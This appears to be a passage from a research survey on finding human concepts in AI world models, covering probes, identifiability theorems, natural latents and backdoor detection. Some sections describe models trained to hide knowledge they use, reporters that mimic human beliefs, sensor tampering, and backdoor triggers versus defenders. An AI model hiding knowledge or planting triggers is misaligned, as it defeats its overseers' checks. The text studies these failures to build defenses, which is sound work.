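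Probes did worse on counting. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on claims about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82, so the layer did contain usable information about the answer, but the probe trained on two-city claims didn't find it. Similarly, probes trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that longer statements may explain part of the drop, and they tested no models with more than 9 billion parameters. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness*, a 2026 study of medical questions, found that negation and a change of question collection worsened the performance of truth probes, while a change of linguistic register mostly didn't.

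These tests leave out human opinion, the most worrying rival to the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added it in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and wrote in the prompt that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. They tried methods that learn from easy labelled examples and methods that use no labels. Most lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding stray punctuation to a solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2.

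Canavan and colleagues tested whether methods could identify which claims in a political dataset were factually correct. Every method except one kind of probe ensemble gave answers that matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. This fairly directly supports the counterargument that, in a model of human data, what somebody thinks can be easier to find than what is true. A larger model might represent truth more prominently, but it might do the same for opinions. Canavan and colleagues also warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people use these methods when they have no correct labels to check the answers against.

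Researchers can also find out what a model has learned without using probes. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. For example, one model replied as if the user were female but denied knowing the user's gender. In the most effective techniques, the researchers wrote the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue from there. Because the model was trained on human text, a suitable opening can make the hidden fact the natural continuation. This works for secrets that people can put into words, and the experimenters had chosen these secrets themselves.

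### Accurate orbits without forces

Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that a model's predictions depend on what the probe reads. A network could compute the diamond's position but not use it. A probe could also assemble the position from scattered activations that the network uses for something else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that if several descriptions of the world are readable from the same activations, probing can't determine which one the model uses.

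They tested a model by teaching it something new. If it really keeps track of a certain state, it should need only a few examples to learn a simple function of that state. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where $R^2$ is the share of variation that a prediction accounts for. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which follows Newton's law:

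$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}.$$

After seeing 1% of the true forces on the planets of our solar system, the model predicted the rest badly. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and searched for formulas that fitted its force predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

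Their results for the board game Othello suggest that models may instead learn about as much of the board as they need to predict a legal next move. A model fine-tuned to reconstruct the board from the moves so far often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one.

A physics simulator produced the orbits, so the orbit model doesn't belong to this class, but it shows that near-perfect prediction doesn't by itself produce the concepts a physicist would use. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), whose training text covers plenty of physics. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the remaining values were poor. A model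 can evidently have a concept available and still not apply it, though the test is weak evidence about stronger models or clearer prompts.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit model failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own randomly initialised code. The network therefore had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it learned this too roughly to compute the distance $r$. Liu and colleagues instead used exact coordinates and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors wouldn't accumulate. They then varied how many past positions the model received as input.

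Two positions are enough to apply Newton's law. If $\mathbf r_i$ is the planet's position at step $i$, $\Delta t$ is the time between steps and $M$ is the mass of the sun, then

$$\mathbf r_{i+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_i-\mathbf r_{i-1}-(\Delta t)^2\,GM\,\frac{\mathbf r_i}{|\mathbf r_i|^3}.$$

With a long history, a model can fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, as Kepler did. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both kinds of quantity.

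| Past positions visible | Force, $R^2$ | Shape of the ellipse, $R^2$ | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | Lower |

The same kind of data therefore led to different internal models, and the one that predicted better used ellipses. An ellipse is also a human concept, so a model that lacks the concept an investigator expects may still have another that people would recognise, though the investigator has to think of looking for it. The table also shows how a probe could mislead. In the model with the long history, the probe for force still has an $R^2$ of about 0.9, so someone who tested only for force might conclude that the model computes its predictions from forces. Liu and colleagues' account of what each model uses also rests on probes, so it is plausible but not proven.

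### One picture, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The first network evolved on Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked the images they liked from a set of 15 and the site made new ones by altering the networks behind them. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers, then trained a copy by SGD from random weights until its picture looked identical.

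Running a network over every pixel also turns each neuron's activity into an image, showing how the skull takes shape. In the evolved network, the left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and changing a single weight can widen the mouth or make the skull wink. In the SGD-trained network, the symmetry doesn't appear until the output, and changing a weight distorts the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues checked whether a different choice of axes would reveal order in the SGD-trained network, but still found a patchwork. Someone looking for a representation of the mouth could find one in the evolved network, but would find little that corresponds to it in the SGD-trained one.

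The second network is a model of human data, since it learned to reproduce a picture that people had selected. Its disorder shows that a model in this class can lack readable variables even when its output is perfect. But this is an extreme case, because the training data covered every pixel the network had to draw. It never had to generalise, and reusing one half of the skull to draw the other had little benefit. A language model constantly processes sentences that weren't in its training data, so it has more to gain from reusing concepts.

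Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem. They cite GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials but got the total wrong every time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. Such errors can disappear as models grow. Kumar and colleagues reply that the skull network makes no visible errors either, so correct answers don't show that the disorder has gone. Their reply is fair, but their claim about large models remains a hypothesis that only work on the models' internals can test.

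### Where human data end

Developers of current systems supplement human data with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers or actions and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The effect on human concepts depends on where the reward comes from. If people give it, training favors predicting what will convince them, which strengthens the machinery that a human simulator needs. Canavan and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of training led models to make false claims that people would rate highly. If the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, human opinion matters less, but training also does less to preserve human concepts, because it reinforces any internal variable that raises the score.

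When a model is trained on its own output or another model's, the text still consists of human words, but the state of the world affects it through the variables of the model that wrote it rather than through a person's beliefs. Training a model to predict this text therefore favors representing those variables, whether or not people have a name for them.

A guarantee for models of human data would therefore cover a system only until other training begins. Extending it would require showing that the later training preserves the relevant variables, or reapplying the method as they change. Mallen and colleagues provide a little evidence about how much the type of further training matters. They normally fine-tuned their models through a small set of added weights. When they adjusted all the weights instead, the share of the gap that their best probe recovered fell from 76% to 69%, averaged over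 all but the largest of their Pythia models. The drop was modest, but it came from brief training on simple questions, and a long period of reinforcement learning could change much more.

During later training, a system could also learn things that no human text contains. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack on the SmartVault that exploits an unknown fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. A system could discover such an attack by trial and error. The question "Is the diamond still there?" would still be in human terms, but the system might work out the answer using variables that it never needed for predicting what people write.

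## Models whose internal variables are fixed by their predictions

A predictor trained on human text and images may learn familiar concepts, but a reporter isn't guaranteed to find them. Another way to narrow the class of world models is to restrict their structure enough that any two models with the same predictions have the same latent variables, apart from harmless differences such as their order. Statisticians call this property identifiability. If it holds, a reporter designed for one model needs only small adjustments to work for others with the same predictions.

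### A rotation that changes no prediction

Suppose two numbers describe the vault. $z_1$ is the diamond's distance to the right of the pedestal's centre, with negative values on the left, and $z_2$ is the lamp's brightness compared with its usual level. They vary independently, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). A predictor uses a function $g$ to turn them into footage.

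A second predictor stores two mixtures instead:

$$y_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad y_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

This rotates every state by 45 degrees. The second predictor undoes the rotation and then applies $g$ to produce the footage. The probability density of a state depends only on $z_1^2+z_2^2$, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so the two predictors assign the same probability to every possible video.

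If the diamond is 2 units left of centre and the lamp is turned up by 2, the first predictor's state is $(-2,2)$ and the second's is $(0,2.83)$. A reporter that reads the first coordinate gives the right position for the first predictor, but for the second it wrongly reports that the diamond is in the centre.

Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, give a general definition. Let $P(W)$ be the distribution of data that a world model $W$ predicts. A class is identifiable up to an equivalence $\sim$ if, for any two members,

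$$P(W_1)=P(W_2)\;\Rightarrow\; W_1\sim W_2 .$$

The equivalence covers differences that don't matter, such as which of two slots a robot's model uses for the red block. Kori and Russo argue that the right equivalence depends on what people want to do with the model. Rotating the internal variables is harmless for forecasting footage, but not for answering a question about the diamond alone.

### Why independence isn't enough

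One restriction is to require the latent variables to be independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this assumption to recover hidden sources from observed mixtures. If the mixing is linear, it works as long as the sources aren't normally distributed, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023). For example, two independent, uniformly distributed variables fill a square. After a 45-degree rotation the square stands on one corner, so an extreme value of one coordinate forces the other close to zero, and the coordinates are no longer independent. Independent normal variables form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so requiring independence doesn't single out the original coordinates.

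Hidden sources are much harder to identify when the mixing is nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function can be any function. For example, given people's heights and weights, we can replace each weight with the person's weight percentile among people of the same height. The percentile is evenly distributed at every height, so it is independent of height. Height then qualifies as a hidden source, even though it is one of the original measurements. In the vault, the brightness of a single pixel could qualify just as well as the diamond's position.

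*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer et al., 2018) proved a stronger version. For any two or more independent latent variables $z$ with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, but almost everywhere each coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$. One such function stretches each variable until it is normally distributed, rotates the result, and undoes the stretching. A method that uses only the observations can't determine whether $z$ or $f(z)$ produced them, so in at least one of the two cases it must return variables that mix the true ones.

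Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and the training settings affected the results more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem doesn't account for any structure that real data may have, and that some models may naturally settle on $z$ rather than $f(z)$. Relying on this would require identifying the structure responsible and checking that it is present.

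### Observing something that changes the latent variables

One useful kind of structure is an additional observed variable $u$, such as the time of day, that affects how the latent variables are distributed. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) assume that the latent variables are independent once $u$ is known.

In the vault, suppose the diamond's position has variance 1 by day and 4 by night, while the lamp's brightness always has variance 1. At night the covariance of the rotated variables is

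$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_1,y_2)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(z_2)-\mathrm{Var}(z_1)}{2}=\frac{1-4}{2}=-1.5 .$$

They are no longer independent given the time, so the rotated predictor isn't in the class.

This also works for nonlinear mixing if the latent variables' distributions change enough with $u$. With $n$ latent variables whose distributions each have $k$ adjustable parameters, the theorem requires $nk+1$ values of $u$ that together vary the parameters in every direction. For example, two normal variables with changing means and variances need five values of $u$. Under some smoothness conditions, the predictions then determine the latent variables up to their order and a rescaling of each one. Normal variables are an exception if only their means change, because rotating them gives independent normal variables with different means.

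In simulations with five latent variables and 40 values of $u$, the variables the method recovered had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while three ordinary versions of the same kind of network failed. Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in their proof for discrete observations and withdrew that part, so the theorem doesn't cover text.

It also requires different states to produce different observations, apart from noise. A real diamond and a perfect fake break this condition if the footage is the only observation. Including the vault's actions and the earlier footage in the observation might restore the condition, but only if they reveal the theft.

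### What labels can settle

Labels on easy cases are enough to undo the rotation. The table shows how the rotated predictor and a "twisted" predictor, described below, represent three states.

| True state | Rotated | Twisted |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | $(0.71,-0.71)$ | $(1,0)$ |
| $(0,1)$ | $(0.71,0.71)$ | $(0,1)$ |
| $(-2,2)$ | $(0,2.83)$ | $(0,2.83)$ |

Suppose people label the diamond's position in the first two states. If the position is $\alpha y_1+\beta y_2$, then

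$$0.71\alpha-0.71\beta=1,\qquad 0.71\alpha+0.71\beta=0,$$

so $\alpha=0.71$ and $\beta=-0.71$. Applied to $(0,2.83)$, this gives $-2$, which is correct even though nobody labelled that state. As with any linear translation, labels on states that span the space are enough.

The twisted predictor leaves every state within distance 2 of the origin unchanged. Further out, it rotates each ring of states by a different angle, reaching 45 degrees at distance 2.83. Rotating a ring doesn't change any state's distance from the origin, so the predictions are again the same. About 86% of states lie within distance 2. If people labelled all of these states correctly, a reporter that reads the first coordinate would match every label, but it would still report that the diamond is in the centre when the true state is $(-2,2)$.

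This is a small case of the two-worlds argument, so labels are most useful when combined with a theorem that rules out twists and leaves only a linear ambiguity.

### Ruling out the twist with consecutive observations

Such a theorem exists for LeJEPA, a method that trains an encoder to give similar representations to related observations, such as consecutive video frames, while keeping the representations normally distributed overall. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero consider $N$ independent, normally distributed latent variables that change a little between observations:

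$$z'=\rho z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh normal noise and $0<\rho<1$. Let $h(z)$ be the representation that the encoder produces in state $z$. They proved that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h(z')-h(z)\|^2\;\ge\;2(1-\rho)N,$$

and that $h$ reaches this minimum only if $h(z)=Qz$ for some rotation or reflection $Q$.

The proof splits $h$ into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. From one observation to the next, the linear part has correlation $\rho$, the quadratic part $\rho^2$ and the cubic part $\rho^3$. With $\rho=0.9$ these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, so any nonlinear part makes consecutive representations less similar and raises the loss. A rotation doesn't raise the loss, but a few labels can correct for it.

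If training stops slightly short of the minimum, the error stays small. When the loss is $\delta$ above the minimum and the representation has exactly the right covariance, the total squared error is at most $D+D^2$, with $D=\delta/(2\rho(1-\rho))$. For $\rho=0.9$ and $\delta=0.018$, this bound is 0.11.

Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among worlds with independent latent variables, a stable distribution and additive noise, the guarantee holds only if the latent variables are normally distributed. In linear ICA, by contrast, normally distributed latent variables are the ones that prevent identification. They concede that nobody can tell from observations alone whether the world's latent variables are normal. They argue that useful quantities are often sums of many small effects, which tend towards a normal distribution. This is plausible for temperature but much less so for whether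 a diamond has been stolen.

### Removing the rotation without labels

Even the rotation may be detectable from how observations depend on the latent variables. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) defines a variable's footprint as the set of observed quantities it affects. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, the diamond's position affects 10 of them, and the lamp affects all 100, for a total of 110 dependencies. After the rotation, both variables affect all 100 pixels, so there are 200 dependencies. DSReg estimates these dependencies from data and looks for the rotation that makes them sparsest.

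If no two variables have the same footprint, and no dependencies happen to cancel out, the sparsest choice recovers every latent variable up to order and sign. The footprints can still overlap, or one can contain another, as in the example. If two variables affect exactly the same pixels, this method can't separate them.

DSReg can be applied to an already trained network, and it doesn't hurt prediction because rotating the network's variables loses no information. On encoders trained from images, it matched a rotation fitted with the true labels. But it needs a method like LeJEPA to first learn variables that are correct up to a rotation, and Zheng and colleagues tested it only on simulated or rendered data.

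### When the system chooses actions

The vault's model must also represent the effects of the vault's actions. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to states that follow $z_{t+1}=Az_t+Ba_t+\xi_t$, where $a_t$ is the action and $\xi_t$ is noise. It gives two conditions under which a predictor recovers both the state and the effects of actions, up to one shared rotation.

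The first condition is that every latent variable is fairly predictable. If the current state and action account for 90% of the variance in the diamond's next position but only 70% of the variance in the lamp's brightness, the guarantee fails. A nonlinear function of the position can be up to $0.9^2=81\%$ predictable, so the encoder might represent that function instead of the brightness. The guarantee would hold if the brightness were 85% predictable.

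The other condition is that the training data contain varied actions in each state. If a policy always does the same thing in a state, we can't learn from the data what another action would have done. If its actions vary only slightly, a predictor can have a small training error and still be badly wrong about untried actions. The possible error is inversely proportional to the variation. The SmartVault searches for unusual action sequences with good footage, so it is likely to choose actions that its data provide little evidence about.

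### Language models

Ordinary language models already satisfy one identifiability result. The final layer represents a text $x$ as a vector $f(x)$, each possible next token $t$ has its own vector $v_t$, and the model's probabilities satisfy

$$\log\frac{p(t\mid x)}{p(t_0\mid x)}=f(x)\cdot(v_t-v_{t_0}).$$

Suppose $f(x)$ has $d$ entries, and there are $d$ tokens and a reference token $t_0$ for which the differences $v_t-v_{t_0}$ are linearly independent. These differences form the columns of an invertible matrix $L$. If a second model with a representation $f'(x)$ of the same width makes the same predictions, and its matrix $L'$ for the same tokens is also invertible, then $L^\top f(x)=L'^\top f'(x)$, so each representation is a linear function of the other.

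This class is practical because developers already train such models, can check the condition from the weights, and give up no performance. But they gain little, because the same equation gives $f(x)$ from the model's output probabilities. A reporter that reads only the final layer therefore has no information beyond the forecast, which the human simulator also uses. The earlier layers may contain more information, but the result doesn't restrict them.

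Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to connect the final layer to human concepts. They suppose that discrete hidden concepts $c$ generate both the text so far and the next token. If the text nearly determines the concepts, and some further conditions hold, then

$$f(x)\approx A\,\big[\log p(c=c_i\mid x)\big]_i+b,$$

where the list covers every combination of concept values. This helps to explain why linear probes often work, and the theory's predictions agreed with experiments on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek model families. But 20 yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations, so a vector with a few thousand entries can't preserve every probability in the list. The concepts are also whatever generated the text, including the writer's mistaken beliefs.

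Two trained models never make exactly the same predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves, for the class of models it studies, that two models can both come arbitrarily close to the best possible likelihood and still have completely dissimilar representations. A similar mechanism produced dissimilar representations in image classifiers that performed about equally well. Closeness under a stricter measure of distance between predictions does guarantee similar representations, but low training loss alone doesn't show that two models are close by that measure.

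### Whether trained models meet the conditions

In simulations designed to match the theory, LeJEPA recovered up to 2,048 latent variables almost perfectly. Klindt and colleagues also tested it on a simulated robot arm with two joints. The $R^2$ between the true joint angles and the learned representation reached 0.95 when they sampled the angles from a normal distribution, but the overall $R^2$ never exceeded 0.5 when they used recordings of an agent pursuing goals. The agent visited only some positions and its joints moved at different speeds, which violated several of the theory's assumptions at once. An AI system trained to pursue goals will normally produce data like these recordings.

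An encoder with fewer dimensions than the world has latent variables keeps some directions of the state and drops the rest, and the method doesn't ensure that it keeps the direction people want to ask about. The normality constraint seems to do little harm in practice, though the representation collapsed when the constraint was too strong. Linear probes for annotated features of photographs scored 0.677 on LeJEPA's representation and 0.589 on that of DINO, an earlier method trained on the same images.

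Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three systems that learn to control simulated objects: DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, which extends the LeJEPA approach to actions. They call a world model faithful if its internal state preserves everything about the true state $s$, and if predicting internally gives the same result as waiting and looking:

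$$\hat f(r(s),a)=r(f(s,a)).$$

Here $f$ is the environment's real response to action $a$, $\hat f$ is the learned one, and $r$ maps true states to internal states.

None of the systems was faithful, even on a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a two-jointed arm. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their internal predictions became inaccurate within a few steps. With camera images as input, all three systems' predictions for the pole diverged from its actual motion within 0.6 seconds. Positions were easy to decode from the internal states, but velocities were harder. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider think that the theory's assumptions may not match these systems, or that the systems' code may not implement the theory properly.

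Their experiments also show why it is hard to check whether a model belongs to the class. When they added noise to a model's predictions of the next state, a probe could still read the current state perfectly. Finding features that make sense to people isn't enough either. Sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, often find such features, but *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that this doesn't imply the features are unique or identifiable.

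### Natural latents

The theorems so far mostly compare models with the same detailed structure. In *Natural Latents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell ask what one agent can guarantee about another whose latent variables may be quite different. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the joint distribution of two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but Alice uses a latent variable $\Lambda^A$ and Bob uses $\Lambda^B$. Wentworth and Lorell want to know when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's.

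Two conditions matter:

- Mediation: $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda$ accounts for everything they have in common.
- Redundancy: either observable alone determines $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. You can measure it in either of two well-separated portions of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about the details of one portion from the details of the other.

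If both agents' variables mediate, Alice has her guarantee exactly when $\Lambda^A$ is a natural latent. This condition is enough because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given the value of $\Lambda^B$, and so are $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. But $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are always equal, and independent variables can always be equal only if they are constant. Each value of $\Lambda^B$ therefore allows only one value of $\Lambda^A$.

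The condition is also necessary. Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent variable, since each trivially mediates between the two. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, each observable must determine hers.

The theorem tolerates small errors. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ measure how far $X_1$ and $X_2$ are from independent given $\Lambda^B$, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ be the most uncertainty about $\Lambda^A$ that can remain after seeing one observable. Then

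$$H(\Lambda^A\mid\Lambda^B)\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\varepsilon_{\text{red}},$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. For example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The majority result of the first batch is almost always the same as that of the second, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The flips are exactly independent given the bias, so the bias determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit.

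The bound gets worse as the number of observables grows, so treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 gives a better bound than treating them as 1,000 separate observables. Some pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be calculated from either observable alone and the two observables are independent given that quantity.

For the vault, the result depends heavily on which observables are chosen. If they are two cameras and a thief may leave a good fake, each camera determines only whether something that looks like a diamond is on the pedestal, so the redundancy condition favours the appearance. Two laboratory tests, one of density and one of heat conduction, would be better, because either can reveal whether the stone is diamond. A predictor that agreed with people about the results of these tests, and had variables that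 explained why the tests agree with each other, would have to encode whether the stone is diamond.

People can check much of this without examining the predictor's internals, since redundancy concerns only their own concept and the observables. They still need to know that the predictor's variables mediate. They also need the predictor's predictions about the observables to match their own. That is doubtful after an ingenious theft, when people expect the stone to pass both tests but the predictor predicts that it will fail.

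Even when all the conditions hold, the translation may be useless in practice. Bob's latent variable can be all of $X_1$, and translating it then means interpreting the first observation from scratch. The theorem does not limit the translation's length or the computation it takes. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. They suggest that systems with limited capacity will tend to represent natural latents anyway, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, but they offer this as an intuition rather than a theorem about training.

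### Restricting the form of programs

Developers could instead allow only programs in which human concepts are easy to find. One proposal starts from simple patterns in sensory data, such as dog-shaped groups of pixels that move together. A simple program can describe how these patterns behave. The proposal's author claims that if physical objects cause the patterns, there must also be a program with a very similar internal structure that describes those objects. If the search covered only programs with this structure, finding the most dog-like thing in one of them would be trivial.

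"Similar" is hard to define here. A commenter suggested a tool from algorithmic information theory that describes a piece of data using a program that generates a set of possible data and a pointer to the actual data within that set. The author replied that this tool compares what programs generate and ignores their internal structure. If the data were a long video of dogs, one of the programs might simulate atoms, and the tool wouldn't help anyone find the clouds of atoms that are dogs. The author still needs a measure of complexity that works across different kinds of model, and a way to match an object in one model with the same object in another.

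The claim that a suitable program must exist is also doubtful. Dogs exist, but the rules that predict their behaviour well may be nothing like the rules for moving patches of pixels.

A developer can enforce this kind of restriction by design, which is an advantage over the theorems about normal distributions and footprints. Checking whether code has a permitted form doesn't require knowing what the world is like, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. But if the permitted programs can express every computation, one of them can simulate an ordinary predictor, with the representation of the diamond hidden inside the simulation, as with Arbital's transparent language. If they can't, they may predict less well than ordinary networks, though nobody has measured the difference.

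## Bounded function classes and learning-theoretic priors

Learning theory studies which sets of functions an algorithm can learn from examples, and how much data and time this takes. It suggests another way to narrow the class of models. Developers could limit how many different functions a predictor can express, or choose a prior from which an agent provably learns to act well.

### Capacity and learnability

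Suppose a rule classifies a stone as diamond exactly when its density lies between two chosen numbers. Such rules can label any two stones with different densities in all four possible ways, because an interval can contain both, either one alone, or neither. They can't label three stones in every way, because no interval contains the least dense and the densest but leaves out the one in between.

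The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of yes-or-no functions is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The density rules have a VC dimension of 2. Labelling $d$ inputs in every way takes $2^d$ different functions, so a class of $N$ functions has a VC dimension of at most $\log_2 N$.

*Computable PAC learning* (Delle Rose, 2023) relates this to "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a framework Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. The learner receives random labelled examples and must, with high probability, return a function nearly as accurate as the best one in the class. A learner can do this exactly when the class has finite VC dimension. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if an algorithm can learn it in time that grows only polynomially as the inputs get longer and the permitted error and chance of failure get smaller.

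The VC dimension also determines roughly how many examples are enough. If the true rule is in a class $\mathcal F$, a method due to Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth can predict the label of a new input from $m-1$ random examples, with an error rate of at most

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)}{m}.$$

With the density rules and 199 labelled stones, it is wrong about at most 1% of new stones.

This guarantee assumes that the new stones come from the same source as the labelled ones, so it doesn't cover a fake that a thief has designed to pass. A tighter limit on capacity doesn't help. A class of only two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, has a VC dimension of 1, the lowest possible for a class with more than one function. A single correct label on a case of successful tampering would identify the right reporter, but people label such cases incorrectly.

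### A game about one altered input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a narrower problem for ARC. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret input, the trigger. They ask when a defender who can see the whole model can recognise the trigger. The game is played with a class $\mathcal F$ of yes-or-no functions:

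1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal F$.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$, but may differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with a probability of 50%, and has to work out which.

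The order matters because if the attacker could choose both the original and altered functions after seeing the trigger, they could make the two look equally normal. In some very simple classes, the defender could then only guess.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the VC dimension almost completely determines the result. The highest probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

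$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon\big)\Big),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Reliable detection is therefore possible when the altered inputs are much rarer than one in $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$.

The defender can achieve this by relearning the function. They label a random sample of inputs with the function they received, learn a new function from the sample, and compare the two functions' outputs on the suspicious input. They repeat this with fresh samples and take a majority vote. Altered inputs are so rare that most samples contain none, so the new functions usually give the original answer. With a VC dimension of 10 and $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, each sample can contain about 200,000 inputs. The chance that a sample includes an altered input is then at most one in five, and with enough votes the defender wins more than 99.9% of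 the time.

For large neural networks, the guarantee is much weaker. A network with $10^{12}$ weights of 16 bits each can express at most $2^{1.6\times10^{13}}$ functions, so its VC dimension is at most $1.6\times10^{13}$. Someone who knew nothing else about the network could rely on the theorem only if the altered inputs were much rarer than one in ten trillion.

### When the defender has limited time

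The general learning method takes exponential time, so Christiano, Hilton and colleagues also ask what a polynomial-time defender can do when $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

| Class of functions | Can a fast defender win reliably? | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Any efficiently PAC-learnable class | Yes | None |
| A certain class of random functions | Yes, although no fast algorithm can learn it | Programs can consult a shared random function |
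| Decision trees of polynomial size | Yes, in about the time it takes to run one tree | All inputs are equally likely |
| All circuits of polynomial size | No | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators exist |

The result for learnable classes uses the same voting method with a faster learner. The converse fails for the random functions. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no permitted alteration and the defender wins trivially. In a less trivial counterexample, permitted alterations exist, but the defender can see from the code whether the input gets special treatment. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues were still looking for a natural class that is easy to defend but hard to learn.

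Decision trees are a natural class for which defending is at least faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. The defender only needs to look at how deep that leaf is.

Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves and $\varepsilon=2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion. A random input reaches any particular leaf at depth 20 or more with a probability of at most $2^{-20}$. The chance that it reaches one of these deep leaves is therefore below $1{,}000/2^{20}$, or about 0.1%. Now suppose the trigger reaches depth $d$ in the original tree and $d^*$ in the altered one. Every input that matches the trigger on the bits checked along both paths reaches the same two leaves, so the trees also disagree on that input. These inputs make up at least $2^{-(d+d^*)}$ of the total, so

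$$2^{-(d+d^*)}\le 2^{-40}, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad d+d^*\ge40 .$$

Since $d$ is almost always below 20, $d^*$ is almost always above 20. A defender who flags every input that reaches depth 20 will catch nearly all triggers with very few false alarms.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing on polynomial-size circuits, even when the altered circuit differs from the original on a single input. But these circuits have descriptions of polynomial length, so their VC dimension is polynomial and a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. Limiting capacity is therefore not enough to make detection practical. The hardness result is also more definite than any negative result ARC previously had for the class of all efficient programs.

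### How far the game resembles ontology identification

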